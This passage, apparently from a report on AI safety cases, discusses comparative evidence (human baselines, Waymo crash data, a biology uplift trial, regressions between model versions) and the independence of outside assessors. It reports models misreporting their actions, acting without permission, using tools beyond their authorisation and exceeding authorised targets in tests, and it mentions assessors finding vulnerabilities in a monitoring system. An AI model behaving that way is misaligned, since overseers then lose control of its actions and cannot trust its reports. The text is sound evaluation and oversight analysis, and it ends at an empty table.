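Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. Almost any outcome could fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, whereas a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage can be clearly wrong. People who refuse to give a number still make the judgement. A manager who releases the coding agent without an estimate has decided that the risk from build scripts is acceptable, but nobody can see which assumption to challenge.

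This reply is convincing when someone will eventually learn the answer. At the coding agent's 100,000 tasks a week, the company can compare the three reviewers' ranges with the actual number of violations after a week of limited use, provided that its monitor catches them. It can then use the result as another seed question for the next version. An estimate that an epidemic has an annual probability between 0.3% and 1.5% is unlikely to be corrected this way, so a developer should not treat an estimate just under its threshold as permission to proceed.

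## Comparative evidence from human baselines and earlier systems

In comparative evidence, the developer measures the system against a baseline, which may be people doing the same work, the previous model, or the world without the system. The developer then argues that the system is acceptable because it is no worse than the baseline and the baseline is acceptable. This avoids having to decide directly how much risk is acceptable, which someone must still do when experts estimate the risk.

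Both premises need evidence. Let R be the system's failure rate, B the baseline's, T the highest rate anyone should tolerate, and *m* the margin by which the system may be worse. The developer has to show that

R ≤ (1 + m)B and (1 + m)B ≤ T.

Developers tend to concentrate on comparing a system's risk with that of a human or earlier-system baseline. But many baselines lack formal certification, as Lee and colleagues note, so the baseline's own risk may well be above the tolerable level.

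Suppose the human contractors who worked on the company's code before the agent completed a forbidden action 6 times in 20,000 tasks, or 3 per 10,000. The agent did so 6 times in 50,000, or 1.2 per 10,000, which is 60% lower. But with so few failures, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.11 to 1.5, so the agent's true rate could be 50% higher than the contractors'. The contractors' rate would also be too high for a customer who can tolerate only 2 per 10,000, so improving on it would not be enough to make the agent acceptable to that customer.

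The rate per task also does not reflect volume. If the contractors did 5,000 tasks a week and the agent does 100,000, violations rise from about 1.5 a week to 12, even though the agent's rate per task is lower.

### People doing the same work

In a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support confident claims about whether humans or models perform better. They also provide a checklist for such studies, from design and recruitment through analysis and reporting.

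A company that wanted a human baseline for the coding agent would face the same choices. If it hired only five contractors, one careless person could account for most of the violations, however many tasks they completed. Recruitment matters as much as sample size, because students hired through an online platform may not know what a permission file is for. Contractors paid per finished task also have much more reason to use a password left in a file than contractors paid by the hour. People who know that researchers are watching will probably behave better than usual, which is the human version of evaluation awareness.

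Tools and time are harder to match between the agent and the human contractors. An agent can read an entire repository in minutes and try a hundred approaches overnight. If the contractors have two hours and no search tool, any difference in results partly reflects working conditions. Many programmers now work with AI assistants, so the company also has to decide whether its baseline is a person working alone or one using a model.

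A weak human baseline biases the comparison in a direction that depends on the claim. Careless contractors make an agent look safe by comparison. But if the claim is that a model is less capable than an expert at something dangerous, poorly motivated experts make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer therefore can't assume that using the weakest available humans gives a conservative result.

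Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and resources, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and give some other point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

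### Waymo and human drivers

The best-developed comparison between an AI system and people is in driving. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

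| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human figures.

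How safe a self-driving fleet looks depends heavily on where the human baseline comes from. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that drove only in Phoenix, as safely as the people there, would look 71% safer than humans if its owner compared it with the San Francisco benchmark. Waymo therefore uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways from the benchmark, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages.

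The human and Waymo figures also have to use the same unit. A crash in American police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for Waymo would nearly double Waymo's apparent crash rate relative to that of human drivers.

Under-reporting also affects the comparison. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, whereas about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Waymo corrects the any-injury benchmark for this. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on this adjustment. Waymo does not correct the serious-injury or airbag benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

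The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes. Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain a police report in time, and if three of those cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%. The category also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it is not evidence about deaths alone, even though the fleet has now covered nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record without a fatality. The miles also span more than one version of the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so roughly a third of the total came in the following six months.

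### A check by the insurers' institute

Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data and its researchers have put the methods through peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, took a different approach. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company markings. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. After exclusions, they judged only 22% of the remaining 736 incidents to be possibly worth reporting.

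This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but their figures for the human drivers differ widely. In San Francisco, people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.27 in the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area.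 Against the IIHS figure, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city would be about half the human rate, instead of a tenth. A developer could fairly claim that such cars are safer than local drivers, but should be much more careful about claiming how many times safer.

IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own reports for the crashes. It could not calculate rates for the other companies because they publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates, but the mix is easy to misread. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the injury crashes, against 17% for human drivers, although Waymo's rate of such crashes is 48% lower. Their share is larger because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is lower by an even greater percentage.

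Waymo's advantage over human drivers shrinks only slightly against a tougher baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern driver assistance. Waymo therefore had 8% as many claims as the first group and 10% as many as the second, which implies that drivers of the newest vehicles have about a fifth fewer claims than average.

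None of this shows that the baseline is acceptable. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe", because human rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate. The researchers add that robotaxis could cancel the benefit by increasing traffic. Waymo likewise uses the comparison to check its safety case after deployment, and argues separately before each release that the system is safe enough.

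### The world without the system

Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers because they replace driving that people would otherwise have done. A model that might help somebody make a virus has no existing worker to compare it with, so the relevant baseline is how many people would succeed without the model. The most reliable way to measure this is to run a trial that withholds the model from randomly chosen participants.

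Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Experts and superforecasters had tried to predict the trial's results. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with objectives but no protocols. One group of 76 had internet access with language models blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

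The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial doesn't support a claim in a safety case that the models gave novices no help. Its results are compatible with effects ranging from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The trial gives reasonable support to the claim that these models did not triple the success rate of such novices, but not to the claim that they did not double it.

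The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual 80% chance would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

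Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the AI group. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers turned to this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But faster progress might well lead to success for someone with more than eight weeks.

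The control group makes these figures useful. A success rate of 68.8% among beginners with AI would look alarming by itself, but more than half of the beginners without AI also succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied a working laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project, so real attempts would be harder. But the models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 can reuse the trial's design, but to rely on its result, the developer would need another trial showing that the new model is no more helpful in a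 laboratory than those were.

A similar experiment is much cheaper for the coding agent. The company could assign the agent to a randomly chosen half of its repositories and people to the rest, then count the leaked passwords and cases of damaged data in each half.

### The previous model

A developer can compare a new model with the previous release more easily than with people, because both models can take the same tests under the same conditions. Many errors in the tests will also affect both models.

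In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, described these as regressions from GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

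Developers therefore need to compare models hazard by hazard. A single score that averaged diligence and honesty could have shown progress, but a more diligent agent that oversteps its permissions and misreports its actions clearly weakens the claim about the coding agent. The earlier comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such trade-off between two measures. OpenAI reported that the newer model handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

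Beating a predecessor can be very weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A model that did so 40% of the time would also have met a standard of "no worse than the last one". The 0% is useful mainly as an absolute result, and its weight depends on the number of tasks and how closely they resemble real work. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

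OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its safety case should compare it with GPT-6, the last model that OpenAI judged fit to release, because GPT-6.2 could be far safer than GPT-6.1 and still be less safe than GPT-6.

### How small steps add up

Even honest comparisons with the previous model can let safety decline. No test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, so a developer has to allow some margin. If each release may be 10% worse than the last, the rate after *n* releases can reach

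Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

After ten releases that is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 times the original rate.

Suppose the coding agent starts at 1.2 forbidden actions per 10,000 tasks and the customer's limit is 2. Even if every update passed its comparison with the previous version, the fifth could bring the rate to 1.93 and the sixth to 2.13, exceeding the limit.

The reviewers probably wouldn't have noticed the increases either. To detect a 10% rise reliably, the company would need about 1,600 failures from the older version. At 1.2 failures per 10,000 tasks, that would take around 14 million tasks. Performance can therefore drift without anyone knowingly approving a worse model. Statisticians call the same problem "biocreep" in drug trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

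The remedy is to keep version 1 as a fixed reference and require every later version to be at most 10% worse than it, so that ten releases share a single 10% allowance. The company can still compare each release with the previous one to catch a sudden regression like GPT-6.1's. If a version is clearly safer than the reference, the company can make it the new reference, but it should never replace the reference with a less safe version. It should also be wary of promoting a version after one unusually good month, because the result may be partly luck.

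To keep a reference for comparison, the developer has to preserve the old model, its settings and its test tasks, and rerun the model whenever the tests change. The comparison is sometimes misleading. A model that stops after ten minutes will never spend an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, so its clean record is a poor standard for a successor that keeps working. An absolute limit, such as the customer's 2 per 10,000, avoids this problem, but somebody has to justify the number.

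### Trains and artificial hips

For decades, French railways have used a comparative rule known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. The rule allows no margin for lower safety, so in principle safety cannot gradually decline from one system to the next, and safer trains raise the standard for later ones. Because the comparison is of overall safety, engineers may accept a slightly higher risk at the doors if the new signalling reduces collision risk by more. Under the same rule, a reduction in laziness might have offset an increase in deception in GPT-6.1 Astra.

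GAMAB suits railways because they have long accident records and a new metro line does much the same job as an old one. The European rail standard EN 50126 describes both GAMAB and a German principle that uses an absolute reference, the lowest natural death rate of any age group. That rate is about 2 in 10,000 a year, among children, and the principle allows a new technical system to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to it.

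American regulation of medical devices is a less reassuring precedent. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it shows the Food and Drug Administration that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. Devices on sale before the law changed in 1976 could serve as predicates even though nobody had systematically assessed them. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the system in 2011 and concluded that clearance was therefore not a determination that a device is safe and effective.

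The chain of comparisons can get long. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip that its maker recalled in 2010, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had already stopped using some of these devices because too many patients needed repeat operations.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 for faults that could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 71% had come through 510(k) and 19% through the stricter procedure for high-risk devices. But far more devices use 510(k), so the 71% doesn't show that they fail more often. A 2023 study by Kadakia and colleagues is more informative because it compared devices within the 510(k) system. Devices whose predicates (the earlier devices they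 are equivalent to) had a recall of the most serious class were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and matching may not remove all of that difference, but the finding is what one would expect if new devices inherit faults from their predicates.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment itself, which prevents long chains of comparisons, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The exception for earlier models resembles the one for devices sold before 1976.

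### Matching a rival's risk

The baseline can also be another developer's model. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because people can already get the same help from a competitor's model. The added risk is called marginal risk.

The problem with arguing from marginal risk is that every developer can do it. If five developers in turn each release a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, each adds a small marginal risk, but together they raise the danger by 61%. If two models would each enable the same attack, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not prevent it.

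Defenders of marginal risk reply that it is still the right measure for deciding on a single release. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding one with safeguards prevents very little harm and denies people its benefits. That argument is hard to fault for a single release, but marginal risk is a poor guide for an industry because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next developer's model.

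Developers have written versions of the argument into their safety frameworks. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both stay below such a threshold, since neither would uniquely enable the scenario.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more careful. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two companies both followed this last condition, they could not keep lowering their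 safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But either could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a "meaningful" increase in risk, so a series of small adjustments could each pass.

A fixed reference helps here as well. Suppose a developer repeats the laboratory trial with three groups of novices, and 5% succeed with the internet alone, 8% with the models already available, and 9% with the new one. The new model raises the success rate by an eighth compared with existing models, and by 80% compared with the internet alone. A developer deciding on one release needs the comparison with existing models, but measuring how much all the releases together have changed the risk requires the group without AI.

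## Institutional evidence from assessors, regulators and the law

Institutional evidence is evidence that someone outside the developer can check, contradict and attach consequences to. It can include an assessor's report, a regulator's inspection, or documents that a company hands over under a court order. In the coding agent's case, this evidence is a report from an outside assessor whom the developer cannot fire over a bad finding.

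An assessor's report is mostly backing evidence. The assessor might confirm that the 2,000 trajectories came from version 3.2, rerun 100 of the test tasks, and search the logs for violations that the developer's scanner missed. The rerun adds a little direct evidence about the agent, but it mainly helps a reader trust the developer's account of the other 1,900. The report can't make up for a weak test. An assessor hired only to check that the developer ran the tasks properly can truthfully confirm that it did, even if the tasks look nothing like the company's real work.

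The weight of the report depends on who selects and pays the assessor, what the assessor can see, which questions are in scope, whether the assessor can publish, and what follows a bad finding. A small calculation shows how some of these interact. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the safety case hides a serious fault. Let *s* be the chance that the fault lies within the assessor's scope, *f* the chance that the assessor then finds it with the access allowed, and *p* the chance that the assessor publishes what it found. If the assessor never reports a fault that isn't there, the chance that a fault remains after a clean report is

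0.2(1 − sfp) / [0.2(1 − sfp) + 0.8].

A clean report lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 6% if *s*, *f* and *p* are each 90%, but only to 18% if each is 50%, which makes the report hardly worth commissioning. The three chances multiply, so even excellent access helps little if the assessor is allowed to examine only a small part of the system.

### Fees, time and bargaining power

Developers usually choose their own assessors, which affects the work even if they don't pay them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. It could therefore survive financially if it fell out with a developer, but it would still need a developer's cooperation to evaluate unreleased models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to such models and its free computing credits encourage a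 "cordial relationship" with AI companies.

Other conflicts of interest are commercial. Accenture, a consulting firm, agreed in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and it already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

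Assessors are often short of time too. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR could report the shortfall because evaluators following AEF-1 answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure lets readers judge how much to discount its findings.

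### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The two companies then signed rather different agreements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is creating three tiers of assessor, and METR is the only assessor with employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject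 to redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research non-profit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models). The table combines the terms described by Reuters, thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Developer and assessor | What the assessor examines | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
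| Anthropic, METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of internal risk teams | No veto over findings; METR can dispute redactions in public |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers unnoticed | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two public reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
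| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, results and safety-case documents | No public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Model internals during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The biggest difference is in scope. METR can report on Anthropic's practices, so it can compare what the company does with what it has promised. thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI engagements has that purpose. For example, nobody in the programme is assigned to check whether OpenAI's staff pause a run within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

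Assessors' access to staff also differs. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo can talk to OpenAI staff whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

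These restrictions would have mattered in the Hugging Face case. An assessor who interviewed only the leaders handling the response in July would not have learned about the message board that another team had seen in May, even if the leaders answered honestly. With permission to search Slack, the assessor might have found it in an afternoon.

OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is a reasonable point about the technical questions, since METR can probably learn more about misbehaviour in training by sampling checkpoints than by reading staff messages. Developers also have good reason to worry about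 security, because every assessor gives attackers another way into the company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Goodfire is the least independent of the assessors. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but a safety case should describe it as technical help. OpenAI also approves individual members of assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but an assessor whose staff need the developer's approval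 has given up some control over its own work.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, on terms Anthropic negotiated, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what assessors could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

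### Redactions, interviews and the reports so far

An assessor that sees a company's confidential information can't publish all of it, so the redaction rules determine how much a reader can check. Anthropic can remove material only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what was removed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

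Apollo's rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also limits the use of interviews where they are most needed, such as for a warning that a manager gave aloud and nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers won't know what was left out.

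Over several earlier reviews, METR has developed a better way to handle redactions. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), it read the unredacted version and judged whether the redactions were justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers who trust METR can then rely on a report despite the missing information. But the more a report is redacted, the more readers must take on trust, and METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic was heavily redacted.

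METR has published several reports since these arrangements began. It released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing such reports for a year before its staff had desks at Anthropic, so the reviews are not in themselves a result of the new access. On 22 October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Assessors can evidently publish unwelcome technical findings under negotiated terms. The reports from OpenAI's November agreements are still to come.

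### The dismissal of three researchers

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's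 commitment to safety* (2026). The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but the company has not said publicly what else it involved. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

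Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public statements, and the two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain a company's secrets to outsiders could easily break an information policy without meaning any harm. Whichever account is right, the effect on the remaining staff matters for an assurance case. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong doesn't know what is safe to tell METR, so the cautious choice is to say very little. A written list of what employees may discuss with a named assessor would help, provided OpenAI couldn't narrow it during an assessment.

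The law may not protect employees' conversations with a private assessor such as METR. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list private assessors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when an audited company loses control of its auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Polluting plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure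 was 59%.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a different system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor reward one. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

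Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the plants that polluted most. The legal limits had not changed, so the plants probably cut pollution because accurate readings would now reach a regulator that could shut down the worst offenders.

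The experiment is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some of these changes apply to AI better than others.

Central payment transfers best to AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. It estimates that a top company would pay $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment. But METR already works without fees, and the fund would control only money, so a developer could still limit what the fund's assessors see.

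Random assignment is harder because there are few leading developers and few organisations able to assess them. The assessors also specialise, so random assignment could give them work outside their expertise, such as sending SecureBio's biologists to look for deception in training logs.

Back-checks need a measurement that a second person can repeat. A second assessor could easily rescore 100 of the coding agent's trajectories and compare the results. But no instrument measures whether training gave a model a reason to deceive, the way a meter measures particulates, so two honest assessors could disagree about it without either making an error. The Gujarat finding about emissions also depended on a regulator that would act, and American developers mostly don't face one.

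### The credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If one agency refused the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. In 2011, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 by Moody's, a leading agency, were eventually downgraded.

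Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a market in AI auditors would fail as the rating agencies did. He is criticising a proposal by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, under which the government would set safety standards and license private verification organisations, and developers they certified would get partial protection from liability. The rating agencies had government approval too. Scholl thinks their behaviour was predictable, because refusing a rating lost them business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival.

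The comparison with credit rating agencies fits Fathom's proposal better than it fits METR. Banks paid for ratings, and investors could rely on a short grade instead of reading the loans. METR takes no fee and publishes its reasoning along with its conclusions. But a developer can still favor assessors who accept its terms, even if it can't choose them for the grades they give. OpenAI agreed to different access with each of its four assessors, and it could invite the most accommodating ones back. Assessors would resemble rating agencies much more closely if a law gave developers something valuable, such as protection from lawsuits, for passing an assessment.

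Random assignment was part of the remedy discussed for the rating agencies. Scholl observes that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make AI auditors improve their methods. That is a drawback, but the Gujarat results suggest that competition for clients can be worse.

### Duties to publish, report and submit to audit

Laws on advanced AI may require a developer to publish its safety plans, report incidents, or let a third party audit its work. Published plans let outsiders hold the company to what it said, and incident reports give them facts about particular failures. Outsiders need an audit to find out whether the company's account is complete.

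| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Publish | Report incidents | Submit to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
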